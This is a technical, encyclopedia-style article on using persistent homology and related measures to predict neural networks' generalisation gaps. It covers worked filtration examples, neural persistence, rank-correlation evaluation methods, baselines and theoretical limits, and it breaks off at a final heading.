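# Persistent homology and other topological measures as predictors of neural network generalisation

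## The generalisation gap and persistent homology

Persistent homology is a method from topology, the study of the properties a shape keeps when it stretches or bends. It records a shape's connected pieces and holes, and the range of scales over which each one lasts. Since 2018, researchers have applied it to the weights of neural networks, the path those weights take during training, the activity of the neurons, and the loss function that training lowers. Much of this work aims to predict how well a network performs on unseen data without using any such data.

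### Training loss, test accuracy and the gap

A neural network turns an input into an output using numerical weights, often millions of them. The training loss measures how wrong the network's predictions are, averaged over the training examples. An optimiser such as stochastic gradient descent lowers this loss by changing the weights in small steps. Test accuracy is the share of correct answers on examples not used in training. The generalisation gap is the difference between a network's performance on its training data and on unseen data. In the figures below, it is training accuracy minus test accuracy, though some authors subtract losses or error rates instead.

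A network with a small generalisation gap can still perform badly. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) points out that the gap is the difference between two errors and doesn't determine how large either one is. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes, a program that picks a class at random gets about 10% right on both the training and test images, so its gap is about zero. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016), a small version of the Inception image classifier trained on the same data reached 100% on the training images and 89.05% on the test images. Its gap is 10.95 points, so a ranking by gap would put it below random guessing.

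The two orderings can also disagree about networks that both learned something. Zhang and colleagues trained a network with a single hidden layer of 512 units with and without weight decay (a penalty on large weights). The network scored 100.0% in training and 50.51% on the test without weight decay, and 99.80% and 50.39% with it. The network trained without weight decay therefore had both the higher test accuracy and the wider gap, 49.49 points against 49.41. These differences are tiny, and another random seed might reverse them. But *In Search of Probeable Generalization Measures* (2021) reports the same pattern as a trend among CIFAR-10 networks trained with the Adam optimiser, where a higher effective rank of the weight matrices went with both higher test accuracy and a larger gap.

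Ranking networks by generalisation gap gives the same order as ranking them by test accuracy when they all fit their training data equally well. The 2020 competition Predicting Generalization in Deep Learning gave entrants sets of trained networks, with their parameters and training data, and asked for a ranking by gap. The organisers had trained every network to a fixed loss threshold, so the two rankings were equivalent, as *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024) notes. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (2023) makes the same observation for CIFAR-10 networks with at most 1% training error. When training accuracy varies, a measure that tracks the gap may not track test accuracy.

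### What a predictor has to improve on

The number of weights in a neural network does not by itself determine the generalisation gap. Classical learning theory suggests it as a predictor because the theory bounds the gap by the capacity of a class of models, meaning how flexibly the class can fit arbitrary data, and for neural networks capacity grows with the number of weights. Zhang and colleagues trained their Inception network, with 1,649,402 weights, on 50,000 images, first with the true labels and then with random ones. It fitted both sets perfectly, but under the same settings its test accuracy was 85.75% with true labels and 9.78% with random ones, giving gaps of about 14 and 90 points. A plain three-layer network with slightly more weights, 1,735,178, never passed 53.35% test accuracy with true labels. Göring, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping Parameter Space*, classified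 CIFAR-10 images by comparing their representations in a network's last hidden layer. The error was 18.0% with a pretrained ResNet-18 of 11.7 million weights and 63.3% with the same architecture and random weights. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that none of this calls for new theory, because older bounds depend on how far a trained network can be compressed and already allow for very large models. He agrees that the raw count is the wrong quantity. Sterkenburg and colleagues are more sceptical of the alternatives, because they know of no theorem that ties a property of an individual model, such as a short description, to good generalisation. A topological measure is also a property of one network or one training run, so its link to the gap needs its own proof or experiments.

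Reliably predicting generalisation without test data would save the labelled examples that engineers now set aside to decide when to stop training or which settings to choose. It could also save computation. *Nowcasting Future Performance for Population Pruning in Survival-of-the-Fittest Training* (2026) describes a method that predicts the later performance of many training runs and uses the predictions to choose which runs to continue. Topological measures compete with models trained to predict a network's accuracy from its weights. *Finite Probes Suffice* (2026) reports that such models rank networks by test accuracy with a Kendall's tau (a rank correlation, where 1 means identical order) of roughly 0.75 to 0.98, depending on the benchmark. These models need a population of networks with known accuracy to learn from, which a topological formula does not. But simple statistics of each layer's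 weights also predict accuracy, and a topological measure may correlate with the generalisation gap only because a confounder such as depth changes both.

### Five points in the plane

Place five points at A = (0, 0), B = (4, 0), C = (4, 3), D = (0, 2) and E = (10, 0). Raise a threshold from zero. When it reaches the distance between two points, draw an edge between them, and when three points are all joined to one another, fill in the triangle. Each stage contains all the earlier ones. A nested sequence like this is called a filtration, and this one is the Vietoris–Rips filtration.

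| Threshold | New edge | Effect | Components |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | five separate points | 5 |
| 2 | AD | A and D merge | 4 |
| 3 | BC | B and C merge | 3 |
| 4 | AB | the two pairs merge | 2 |
| 4.12 | CD | a loop A–B–C–D closes | 2 |
| 4.47 | BD | two triangles fill the loop | 2 |
| 5 | AC | no lasting change | 2 |
| 6 | BE | E joins the rest | 1 |

The last three edges, CE, AE and DE, arrive at 6.71, 10 and 10.20 and change nothing that lasts.

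A persistence diagram lists the threshold at which each topological feature appears (its birth) and the threshold at which it disappears (its death). Connected components are labelled H0. All five components here have birth 0, because the points are present from the start. One component dies at each merger, at thresholds 2, 3, 4 and 6, and the fifth never dies, so the H0 diagram is (0, 2), (0, 3), (0, 4), (0, 6) and (0, ∞). A feature's lifetime, also called its persistence, is its death minus its birth, so the finite lifetimes are 2, 3, 4 and 6. *Fibers of point cloud persistence* (2024) proves that *n* points always give *n* H0 intervals, all starting at 0.

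The four edges that caused mergers, AD, BC, AB and BE, join all five points without forming a loop, so they form a spanning tree. Their total length of 15 is the smallest possible, which makes this the minimum spanning tree. For any set of points, the edges that cause mergers form a minimum spanning tree. A standard way to build one, which *Chromatic Topological Data Analysis* (2024) sets out, goes through the edges from shortest to longest and keeps each one unless it closes a loop with those already kept. An edge closes no loop exactly when its two ends lie in different components, and adding it then merges them. The kept edges are therefore the ones that cause H0 deaths. If several edges have equal length, there may be several minimum spanning trees, but they all have the same list of edge lengths, which *Persistence landscape velocity* (2026) identifies with the finite H0 deaths. The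 same list gives the merge heights in single-linkage clustering, a much older statistical method.

The equivalence makes H0 quick to compute, since the main work is sorting the edges. It also shows how little information H0 retains about the arrangement of the points. Five points on a straight line at 0, 2, 5, 9 and 15 have gaps of 2, 3, 4 and 6, so their H0 diagram is identical to the one above, although the arrangement is quite different and contains no loop. Any number derived from an H0 diagram of distances is a function of the edge lengths of a tree, so a simpler summary of the same distances might work as well.

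Some authors index the filtration by the distance between two points, as here, and others by the radius of balls growing around each point. Two balls touch when their radius is half the distance between their centres, so the second convention halves every H0 death value, which affects comparisons between papers.

H1 describes loops, and computing it requires the triangles as well as the edges. A circle and a filled disc each have one component, but only the circle has a loop. In the example, the edge CD closes the quadrilateral A–B–C–D at 4.12. Its interior is empty because neither diagonal has entered yet. At 4.47 the diagonal BD splits the quadrilateral into two triangles, both of which fill in, and the loop dies. Later edges also close loops, but triangles fill these at the same threshold. The H1 diagram has a single point, (4.12, 4.47), with a lifetime of 0.35. Analysts usually read long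 lifetimes as real structure and short ones as noise, and 0.35 would count as noise beside the component that lasted until 6. *A fractal dimension for measures via persistent homology* (2018) illustrates the contrast with 21 points that form two loops, one short-lived and one long-lived. The minimum spanning tree contains no information about either kind of loop.

### Edges from strongest to weakest

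When the edges of a graph carry strengths instead of distances, the natural order is reversed. The threshold starts at the largest weight and falls, and an edge enters once its weight is at least as large as the threshold. Suppose a layer connects two neurons, *p* and *q*, to three others, *x*, *y* and *z*, and the absolute values of the six weights, divided by the largest, are 1.0 for *p–x*, 0.8 for *q–y*, 0.7 for *p–y*, 0.5 for *q–x*, 0.3 for *p–z* and 0.1 for *q–z*. The first three edges each merge two components. The edge *q–x* then closes a loop, *p–z* connects the last neuron, *z*, and *q–z* closes another loop.

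The four merging edges, 1.0, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.3, form the maximum spanning tree, the spanning tree with the greatest total weight. In *Neural Persistence*, Rieck, Togninalli and colleagues (2018) set the birth of every component at 1, so deaths lie below births and the lifetimes in this layer are 0, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.7. With this convention, stronger edges in the tree give shorter lifetimes. Rieck and colleagues use these values to compute a summary of each layer, called its neural persistence. Other authors use an edge's position in the sorted list as the threshold, a construction that Ballester, Casacuberta and Escalera (2023) describe in their survey, *Topological Data Analysis for Neural Network Analysis*. The resulting diagram depends only on the order of the weights, unless the weights are substituted back in.

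### Four objects, four kinds of component

A layer's weights form a graph whose vertices are the neurons on either side of the layer and whose edges are the connections between them. Edges are added from strongest to weakest as a threshold on connection strength falls. At each threshold, a component is a group of neurons linked by connections at least that strong. The calculation needs only the weights, not data. Edges only join neurons on opposite sides of the layer, so the graph contains no triangles and its loops are never filled in.

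The training trajectory is the sequence of weight vectors that an optimiser visits. Birdal, Lou and colleagues (2021), in *Intrinsic Dimension, Persistent Homology and Generalization in Neural Networks*, treat it as a cloud of points. Each point is the network's complete set of weights at one moment in training, and the distance between two points is the distance between their weight vectors. The five-point example applies directly, with millions of dimensions in place of two. A component is a set of moments in training connected by jumps no longer than the threshold. Birdal and colleagues propose using the result to tune training settings without test data. The method requires weights saved during training, which are generally missing for networks downloaded ready-trained. *Predicting the generalization gap in neural networks using topological data analysis* (2022) notes this limitation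 in one earlier approach.

That 2022 paper belongs to a third line of work, which starts from activations, the numbers that neurons output when the network processes an input. Researchers run training examples through the trained network and treat each neuron as a point defined by its list of activations. Two neurons are close if their activations follow a similar pattern across the examples. A component is a group of neurons linked by a chain of such similarities, whether or not any weight connects them. The method needs training inputs but no test data.

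The loss surface is the training loss as a function of the weights. At each threshold, the filtration includes every weight setting whose loss is at or below that threshold. Each component is a basin, a connected region of these settings. Basins can be born at different thresholds, because each appears at its own minimum loss. If two basins have minimum losses of 0.1 and 0.4, and the lowest pass between them is at 0.9, they merge at 0.9. By convention the younger basin, born at 0.4, dies, which gives the H0 point (0.4, 0.9), and the deeper one persists. Nobody can compute the loss at every setting of millions of weights, so researchers sample it. For example, *Categorical Invariants of Learning Dynamics* (2025) describes diagrams computed from the loss around each trained network.

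A diagram of one object doesn't directly describe another, even though the four kinds of diagram look alike. Two training runs can reach the same final weights, one by a short path and the other by a long, indirect one. Their final networks have identical layer graphs and activations, but their trajectories can have very different diagrams. Conversely, adding the same vector to every point of a trajectory preserves all the distances, and therefore the diagram, but it changes every network along the path, and the new networks may classify nothing correctly.

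## How to test whether a measure predicts generalisation

To test a measure, researchers train many networks with different settings, compute the measure and the generalisation gap for each one, and check whether the networks fall in the same order on both. They compare orders because a useful measure need not be on the same scale as the gap. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, set the pattern that later evaluations follow. They varied seven settings: batch size (the number of training examples per optimiser step), dropout (the chance of switching each unit off during a step), learning rate (the size of the steps), depth, width, weight decay and optimiser. With three values for each, they trained 3⁷ = 2,187 networks on CIFAR-10 and compared more than 40 measures, none of them topological.

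Jiang and colleagues stopped each run when its training loss reached 0.01. Some networks learn faster than others, so stopping after a fixed number of steps would leave them with different training losses, and the loss alone would then predict the generalisation gap. Jiang and colleagues excluded the networks that never reached this threshold, which were fewer than 5% of the total.

### Six networks

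Here are six invented networks. Only depth and learning rate vary, and each depth has the same three learning rates.

| Depth | Learning rate | Measure | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | low | 0.30 | 4 |
| 2 | medium | 0.32 | 3 |
| 2 | high | 0.34 | 2 |
| 8 | low | 0.60 | 10 |
| 8 | medium | 0.62 | 9 |
| 8 | high | 0.64 | 8 |

The Pearson correlation, which shows how closely the points follow a straight line, is 0.93. On a scatter plot, the measure would look like an excellent predictor.

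Kendall's tau depends only on the order of the values. A pair of networks is concordant if the network with the higher measure also has the larger generalisation gap, and discordant if it has the smaller one. Tau is the number of concordant pairs minus the number of discordant pairs, divided by the total number of pairs. Six networks form 15 pairs. The nine pairs that mix depths are all concordant and the six pairs at equal depth are all discordant, so tau is (9 − 6)/15 = 0.2. Within each depth, tau is −1, so an engineer who fixed the depth and used the measure to choose a learning rate would pick the network with the largest gap.

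Spearman's rho, the Pearson correlation of the two sets of ranks, is 0.54 for the same six networks. A rho from one paper therefore can't be compared with a tau from another. *Takeuchi's Information Criteria as Generalization Measures for DNNs Close to NTK Regime* (2026) reports a rho of −0.63 and a tau of −0.44 for one three-layer network.

### Holding the other settings fixed

Jiang and colleagues introduced the granulated Kendall coefficient to deal with this problem. For each setting *i*, they group networks that differ only in that setting, compute tau within each group and average the results to get ψᵢ. The mean of ψᵢ over all the settings is Ψ. In the example, each depth group contains two networks with the same learning rate. The deeper one always has the higher measure and the larger gap, so ψ for depth is +1. Each learning-rate group contains three networks of the same depth, and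 ψ for learning rate is −1. Ψ is therefore 0.

This correction matters because a measure can reach a substantial pooled tau by recording depth alone. In the networks of Jiang and colleagues, a measure of this kind, with networks of equal depth ranked at random, had a pooled tau of 0.362 but a Ψ of only 0.11.

However, averaging also discards information. In the example, Ψ is 0, as if the measure and the gap were unrelated, but they are perfectly related in two opposite ways. Tan, García-Redondo and colleagues (2024) object in *On the Limitations of Fractal Dimension as a Measure of Generalization* that averaging can mask a strong correlation at particular values of a setting. Reporting each ψᵢ as well as Ψ solves this problem.

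Partial correlation removes the influence of a setting by regressing both the measure and the gap on that setting, then correlating what is left over (the residuals). Removing depth from the example leaves −0.02, 0 and 0.02 for the measure at each depth, and 1, 0 and −1 for the gap, so the partial correlation is −1. Removing learning rate instead leaves only the difference between depths, and the partial correlation is +1. Removing both leaves no variation in the measure, because depth and learning rate together determine it. Anyone reporting a partial correlation therefore has to state which settings they removed and why. Tan and colleagues condition on learning rate at each fixed batch size, and then compute rank correlations.

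The third tool of Jiang and colleagues is conditional mutual information. For every pair of networks they record two signs: which network has the higher measure (V) and which has the larger gap (G). Mutual information is the amount that knowing V reduces uncertainty about G. The conditional version computes it among pairs for which the values *s* of some settings S are already known:

I(V; G | S) = Σ p(*s*) Σ p(*v*, *g* | *s*) log [ p(*v*, *g* | *s*) / ( p(*v* | *s*) p(*g* | *s*) ) ]

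Dividing by the uncertainty about G that remains when S is known gives a score from 0 to 1. Jiang and colleagues take the lowest score over every choice of S containing at most two settings. If S contained all the settings, no uncertainty would remain and the score would be undefined. A score near 0 for some S suggests that the settings in S explain the correlation.

Mutual information does not show whether a measure orders networks correctly or backwards. In the example, the score is 0.03 over all 15 pairs but 1, the maximum, among pairs of equal depth, although the measure orders every such pair backwards. Real networks can also score higher on a measure that orders them backwards. A bound that Jiang and colleagues computed from the spectral norms of the layers (how far each layer can stretch its input) scored 0.036, while the path norm (a sum over the paths through the network) scored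 0.024. But the spectral bound's pooled tau was −0.54, so networks with a higher bound tended to generalise better, the opposite of what the theory behind the bound suggests.

Each of these controls can also remove a real effect. If a higher learning rate narrows the gap by changing the shape of the training trajectory, then the shape does explain the gap, but comparing networks trained at the same learning rate would hide most of the evidence. Networks with identical settings and different random seeds help, because differences in the measure among them can't come from the settings.

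### Averages and worst cases

A measure can do well on average and still fail consistently when one particular hyperparameter changes. Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (*In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, 2020) argue that a theory of generalisation should hold in every setting it claims to cover, so they look at the worst case. They take two configurations that differ in one hyperparameter, train ten networks with different seeds for each, and compare all 100 pairs across the two configurations. The sign-error is the share of pairs that the measure puts in the wrong order. In the six-network example it is 0 when depth changes and 1 when learning rate changes, so the average is 0.5 and the worst case is 1.

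Dziugaite and colleagues applied this test to 24 measures and about 1.6 million pairs of networks, trained on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. For every measure there was at least one change of settings where it gave the wrong order for all seeds. The failures followed a pattern:

- Most measures correctly predicted the effect of a larger training set. Some measures based on weight norms went the wrong way for small, shallow networks.
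- Changes of depth defeated most measures. One measure, from a family of bounds called PAC-Bayes, did well when depth rose from 3 to 4 and failed completely from 4 to 5.
- Norm-based measures did better than the others when the learning rate changed.

The worst case is a severe standard, since a measure can fail it on one bad comparison among thousands. Dziugaite and colleagues also report the 90th percentile of the sign-error, and several measures had a low error in 90% of the SVHN comparisons. Someone choosing a learning rate needs the error on comparisons between learning rates.

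Noise can also distort the result, because chance decides which of two nearly equal gaps is larger. Dziugaite and colleagues therefore discard comparisons in which the difference is too small for the test set to resolve. They kept only 328 of their 4,000 comparisons between widths. *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift* (Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues, 2026) similarly gives more weight to pairs whose gaps differ more. With 10,000 test images, its formula gives no weight to a pair whose gaps differ by less than about two percentage points. That would eliminate the one-point differences in the six-network example and leave very little evidence about learning rate.

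### What depth, width and training-set size change

Depth, width and training-set size can each change a topological measure through simple arithmetic, and each can change the gap for unrelated reasons.

Depth is the first thing to control for, because it can affect both the measure and the generalisation gap. Many topological measures compute one value per layer and average them. Suppose every hidden layer has the value 0.6 and the output layer has 0.3. The average is 0.45 for a two-layer network and 0.56 for an eight-layer one, although the values for each kind of layer are the same. A sum would rise from 0.9 to 4.5. When Jiang and colleagues compared networks that differed only in depth, the deeper ones usually had smaller gaps, and ranking them on that assumption gave an average tau of 0.909. The control is to compare networks of equal depth, or the same layer across networks, and to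 report how well depth alone predicts the gap.

Width changes both the number of lifetimes and their length. A layer with *m* neurons on one side and *n* on the other has a spanning tree of *m* + *n* − 1 edges, so a wider layer has more lifetimes. The lifetimes also get shorter, because each neuron's strongest connection is always in the maximum spanning tree and tends to be stronger when the neuron has more connections. If the strengths were random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, the strongest of 10 would average 0.91 and the strongest of 1,000 would average 0.999. With births at 1, these connections would have lifetimes of about 0.09 and 0.001, without any learning. Dividing the total lifetime by the number of edges in the tree corrects for the number of lifetimes but not for their length.

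Width also stretches the training trajectory. Doubling the width of two neighbouring hidden layers from 100 to 200 neurons raises the number of weights between them from 10,000 to 40,000. If each weight moves as far as before, the distance between the weights at any two moments in training doubles, and so does every H0 lifetime. This changes the total lifetime but not the persistent homology dimension (PH dimension), a fractal dimension that depends on how fast the total lifetime grows as points are added. The gap barely changes with width in many networks, which is why so few of the width comparisons of Dziugaite and colleagues survived their noise filter. The control is to keep width fixed, and to test separately whether the measure tracks the gap when only width varies.

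Training-set size affects a trajectory by changing the number of training steps. With batches of 100 and 50 passes through the data, 10,000 examples give 5,000 steps and 50,000 examples give 25,000. If each step contributes a point, the larger training set produces a cloud with five times as many points. This affects the lifetime sum, which *A Survey on Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds* (Leroux, Marcus and Roger, 2026) defines as the sum of the edge lengths in the cloud's minimum spanning tree, each raised to a power alpha.

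Take a straight path of length 1 and record equally spaced points along it. With 101 points there are 100 edges of length 0.01, and with 10,001 points there are 10,000 edges of length 0.0001. The lifetime sums are:

| Alpha | 101 points | 10,001 points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 100 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |

The path is the same in both cases. A larger training set usually narrows the generalisation gap, so the number of points alone would make the lifetime sum correlate negatively with the gap at alpha 0.5 and positively at alpha 2.

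A controlled comparison uses the same number of points from every run. Tan and colleagues, for example, train each network until it converges and then record 5,000 further steps. The theory also gives a reason to include training-set size in the measure. The bounds that Leroux and colleagues survey share the form gap ≲ √((C + other terms)/n), where C is a complexity term such as a lifetime sum and n is the number of training examples. The theory therefore doesn't support ranking networks trained on different amounts of data by lifetime sum alone. But a formula that divides by n will correlate with the gap whatever its numerator, so the comparison must include n alone as a baseline.

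Researchers comparing activations can pass the same number of training examples through every network. *A Topological Signature of Learning under Noisy Labels* (2026) states that sampling, class geometry and the scale of distances influence persistence in a cloud of activations. To separate these influences, its experiments normalise the data and vary which pairs of classes receive conflicting labels, choosing pairs by the distance between their centres in a network trained on clean labels.

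### Simple baselines and shuffled data

A topological measure is worth its cost only if it predicts better than something cheaper. Jiang and colleagues give a useful set of reference values for CIFAR-10:

| Measure | Pooled tau | Ψ |
|---|---|---|
| Number of weights | −0.175 | −0.154 |
| Norm of the weights | 0.073 | 0.052 |
| Final training loss | 0.149 | 0.147 |
| Path norm | 0.373 | 0.311 |
| Sharpness, scaled by weight size | 0.484 | 0.516 |
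| True gap plus random noise | 0.714 | 0.487 |

Sharpness measures how much the training loss rises when the weights move slightly. The last row is the true gap plus noise with a standard deviation of two percentage points. This noisy gap has a lower Ψ than pooled tau because networks that differ in one setting often have similar gaps, so the noise can reverse their order. The final training loss still has some predictive value even though Jiang and colleagues tried to make it equal in all networks.

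For topological measures, the natural baselines are the norm and variance of the weights, the learning rate, depth and width. Tan and colleagues compared PH dimension with the weight norm and the ratio of learning rate to batch size, and in every experiment the norm had a stronger Spearman correlation with the generalisation gap than PH dimension did. The engineer chooses the learning rate, so nobody has to measure it. If it predicts the gap as well as a topological measure does, the simplest explanation is that the learning rate affects both the measure and the gap.

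Baselines matter for choosing a network as well as for correlation. Nakai and colleagues use each measure to select one network from a set of candidates, then compute the normalised regret, which is the selected network's gap minus the smallest gap, divided by the range of gaps. The regret is 0 for the best choice and 1 for the worst. In the six-network example, the network with the lowest measure has a gap of 4, so the regret is (4 − 2)/(10 − 2) = 0.25. Choosing at random among the three networks of depth 2 gives an expected regret of 0.125. The measure therefore does worse than depth alone, even though its Pearson correlation with the gap is 0.93.

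Nakai and colleagues measure the gap as accuracy on clean training images minus accuracy on test images with added blur, noise and other distortions. The best measure, a form of sharpness, had a mean regret of 0.132, compared with 0.178 for accuracy on held-out clean images and 0.394 for a random choice. The uncertainty ranges of sharpness and held-out accuracy overlap, so the advantage over a plain validation set is small and perhaps absent. *Flatness After All?* (2025) also uses cross-validation as its baseline, and reports a Kendall's tau of up to 0.84 between the gap and a measure of loss curvature.

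Free parameters can make a measure look better than it is. The sharpness measure in *Rényi Sharpness* (2025) has a parameter alpha, and the figures show the value of alpha that correlates best with the generalisation gap. The highest of many correlations will be high partly by chance, even if each one is accurate. The same risk applies to the power alpha in a lifetime sum and to the many possible summaries of a persistence diagram. To control for this, one can choose the parameter or summary on one set of networks and report the correlation on another.

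A permutation test shows how large a correlation can arise by chance. It randomly reassigns the gaps to the networks many times, recomputes the correlation each time and counts how often it is at least as large as the observed one. The six gaps have 720 possible arrangements, and 36 of them give a Pearson correlation of 0.93 or more, a chance of 5%. This low figure reflects the effect of depth, because the 36 are exactly the arrangements that keep the large gaps at depth 8. If one shuffles only among networks of equal depth, every arrangement gives at least 0.93, and the observed arrangement gives the lowest value of all. Tan and colleagues remove the influence of the settings by using a permutation test on partial correlations.

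Another test is to shuffle the weights within each layer instead of shuffling the gaps. This keeps the weights' distribution, and therefore their norm and variance, but destroys their arrangement. If the topological measure hardly changes, it was summarising the distribution, and a simpler statistic should work as well. For a trajectory, the equivalent is a random walk with the same step lengths.

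### Stability when the network barely changes

The opposite check is to change the training in a way that hardly affects performance and see whether the measure changes. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, did this for many measures computed from trained networks. They trained a ResNet-50 on FashionMNIST, a set of small clothing images, and computed the path norm for different training-set sizes. With stochastic gradient descent, the path norm started near 100,000 and fell steadily as the data grew. With the Adam optimiser at the same learning rate, it was near 0.1 and both fell and rose. Reducing Adam's learning rate from 0.01 to 0.001 raised it above 100,000. The test error was similar in all three cases.

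Zhang and Louis recommend three checks for any new measure: varying the optimiser and learning rate, testing whether the measure ranks datasets by difficulty and responds to wrong labels, and testing whether it keeps drifting after the network has fitted all its training data. They also describe a training schedule that enlarges the weights of certain networks without changing any prediction. This schedule is a useful test for topological measures because a lifetime sum over distances between weight vectors would grow with the weights.

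Stability isn't enough, however. Zhang and Louis found that the number of parameters is almost perfectly stable, but it predicts generalisation poorly. Their critics reasonably argue that a measure should respond to the optimiser, since the optimiser affects which solution training finds. Zhang and Louis accept this, and object only to large changes in the measure when predictions and test error stay nearly the same.

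A measure can also predict generalisation for one architecture or dataset and fail for another. The 2026 evaluation of Takeuchi's information criterion, which compares the variability of gradients with the curvature of the loss, found Kendall correlations with the gap from −0.44 to 0.24 across four small architectures on the same data. The correlation was high only where the networks had many parameters per training example. Nakai and colleagues likewise found that a measure that ranks networks well on clean test images does not necessarily do so on distorted ones.

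### A theoretical limit

*Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues, 2023) proves that when a network has far more capacity than data, no formula that uses only the training set and the trained network can estimate test error accurately for every learning algorithm and every kind of data. For example, suppose the networks can label a set of *d* inputs in any possible way, and one of them is trained on half of the inputs and fits that half perfectly. If the true labels of the other half agree with the network, its error over all *d* inputs is 0. If those labels are random, the network is wrong on about half of the unseen inputs, so its error is about 1/4. The training set and the network are the same in both cases, so the formula must give the same estimate. The estimate with the smallest worst-case error is about 1/8, which is off by about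 1/8 in both cases.

Neural persistence and the persistence of activations use only the network and the training data, so the theorem would apply to any bound based on them alone. A trajectory also contains information about the optimiser. For measures that use such information, Gastpar and colleagues prove that an algorithm that learns some tasks well can't have an error that is easy to estimate on all tasks. In one case with 11 possible labels, no estimator can get within 0.45 of the true error more than 60% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin flip.

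Real photographs don't have random labels. Gastpar and colleagues also acknowledge that researchers disagree about which published bounds their theorems cover. The theorems concern the size of the error, not the order of a particular set of networks, so a measure could still have a high Kendall's tau on, say, convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10. Gastpar and colleagues ask anyone who proposes a bound to state the data or the algorithms for which it should be accurate. For a topological measure, that means naming the architectures, datasets and range of settings in which its ranking has held up.

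## Neural persistence and early stopping

Neural persistence summarises the H0 diagrams of a network's layers in one number, using only the weights. Rieck and colleagues designed it for fully connected networks. They describe it as a measure of structural complexity and expect it to rise as a network learns. Its main practical use is deciding when to stop training. Rieck and colleagues report accuracies, not generalisation gaps, so their experiments can show only whether neural persistence tracks accuracy.

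### From weights to one number

The calculation has five steps:

1. Take the absolute value of every weight and divide it by the largest absolute weight in the whole network. Every connection now has a strength between 0 and 1.
2. In each layer, add the edges from strongest to weakest, with every birth set at 1, and record the strength of each merging edge as a death.
3. Subtract each death from 1 to get the lifetimes. Raise them to a power *p*, add them up and take the *p*-th root. This is the *p*-norm of the diagram, and *p* is usually 2.
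4. Divide by the largest value that a layer of this size can reach.
5. Average the results over all layers.

Suppose a layer has two inputs, A and B, and three outputs, *x*, *y* and *z*. After step 1, the connections from A to *x*, *y* and *z* have strengths 1, 0.8 and 0.2, and those from B have strengths 0.7, 0.6 and 0.1.

| Strength | Edge | Effect | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | A–*x* | A and *x* merge | 0 |
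| 0.8 | A–*y* | *y* joins them | 0.2 |
| 0.7 | B–*x* | B joins them | 0.3 |
| 0.6 | B–*y* | closes a loop | none |
| 0.2 | A–*z* | *z* joins them | 0.8 |
| 0.1 | B–*z* | closes a loop | none |

The maximum spanning tree keeps the edges with strengths 1, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.2. The squares of the four lifetimes add up to 0.77. One component survives to the end, and Girrbach, Christensen and colleagues (2023), in *Addressing caveats of neural persistence with deep graph persistence*, count its lifetime as 1. The total is then 1.77 and its square root is 1.33. For five neurons and *p* = 2 the divisor in step 4 is √(5 − 1) = 2, so the normalised neural persistence is 0.67. For a layer with *n* inputs and *m* outputs, the formula is

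[ (1 + Σ (1 − *w*)^*p*) / (*n* + *m* − 1) ]^(1/*p*)

where *w* runs over the strengths of the *n* + *m* − 1 edges in the tree. The surviving component supplies more than half of the total in this tiny layer. Between two layers of 650 neurons the tree has 1,299 edges, and the extra 1 hardly matters.

The divisor comes from a theorem of Rieck and colleagues, which bounds the neural persistence of a layer with *N* neurons between 0 and (*w*max − *w*min)(*N* − 1)^(1/*p*), where *w*max and *w*min are the layer's strongest and weakest connections. The value is 0 when all connections are equally strong, because every merger then happens at once. It reaches the maximum when one connection is strong and all the others are equally weak. A high value therefore means that a few connections are much stronger than the rest.

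In the proof, the surviving component ends at the layer's weakest edge. In the worked layer, this gives the component a lifetime of 0.9. The layer's unnormalised value is then 1.26 and its maximum is 1.8, so the normalised value is 0.70 instead of 0.67. This difference alone may make values from different papers incomparable.

A second theorem gives lower and upper bounds on the value without building the tree. The tree can only use weights from the layer, so the value can't be lower than if the tree used the strongest weights, or higher than if it used the weakest. Rieck and colleagues found that the lower bound was closer to the true value, because most trained layers have many small weights and a few large ones.

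The calculation takes little compute. Sorting *n* weights takes a number of operations proportional to *n* log *n*. The algorithm finds mergers with a union-find data structure, which stores a representative neuron for each component. An edge merges two components if its ends have different representatives. The time for these checks grows almost in proportion to *n*, so sorting dominates the running time. A network with 784 inputs, hidden layers of 300 and 100 neurons and 10 outputs has 266,200 weights, not counting biases (constant terms). Checking it every quarter of an epoch (one pass through the training data) for 40 epochs requires 160 such sorts.

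### What the normalisation does not remove

Dividing by the maximum is meant to make layers of different sizes comparable, but it doesn't fully succeed. Girrbach and colleagues filled matrices of many sizes with random numbers from uniform, normal and heavily skewed distributions. For every distribution, the average normalised value fell as the matrix grew. A layer of any size can reach the maximum, but larger layers need a more lopsided set of weights to do so. With a fixed distribution, wider layers have shorter lifetimes, so comparisons between networks of different widths need to control for width even after normalisation.

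Neural persistence also has a problem with scale. Multiplying all the weights by the same number leaves it unchanged, because step 1 cancels the factor. But in a network of ReLU units, which output positive inputs unchanged and turn negative ones into 0, dividing all the weights and biases of one layer by 10 and multiplying the weights of the next layer by 10 leaves the network's predictions unchanged.

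Suppose the worked layer undergoes this division and the strongest connection in the next layer was also 1 beforehand. After step 1, the worked layer's tree has strengths 0.01, 0.008, 0.007 and 0.002, and its normalised value rises from 0.67 to 1.11, while the next layer's value stays the same. The result exceeds 1 because the divisor is meant for a layer that contains the network's largest weight, which this layer no longer does. In large layers the excess over 1 would be negligible, but the change in the value would not be. Ordinary training does not apply such exact rescalings, but the example shows that neural persistence can change when the weights change, even if the function they compute does not.

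### What raises the value

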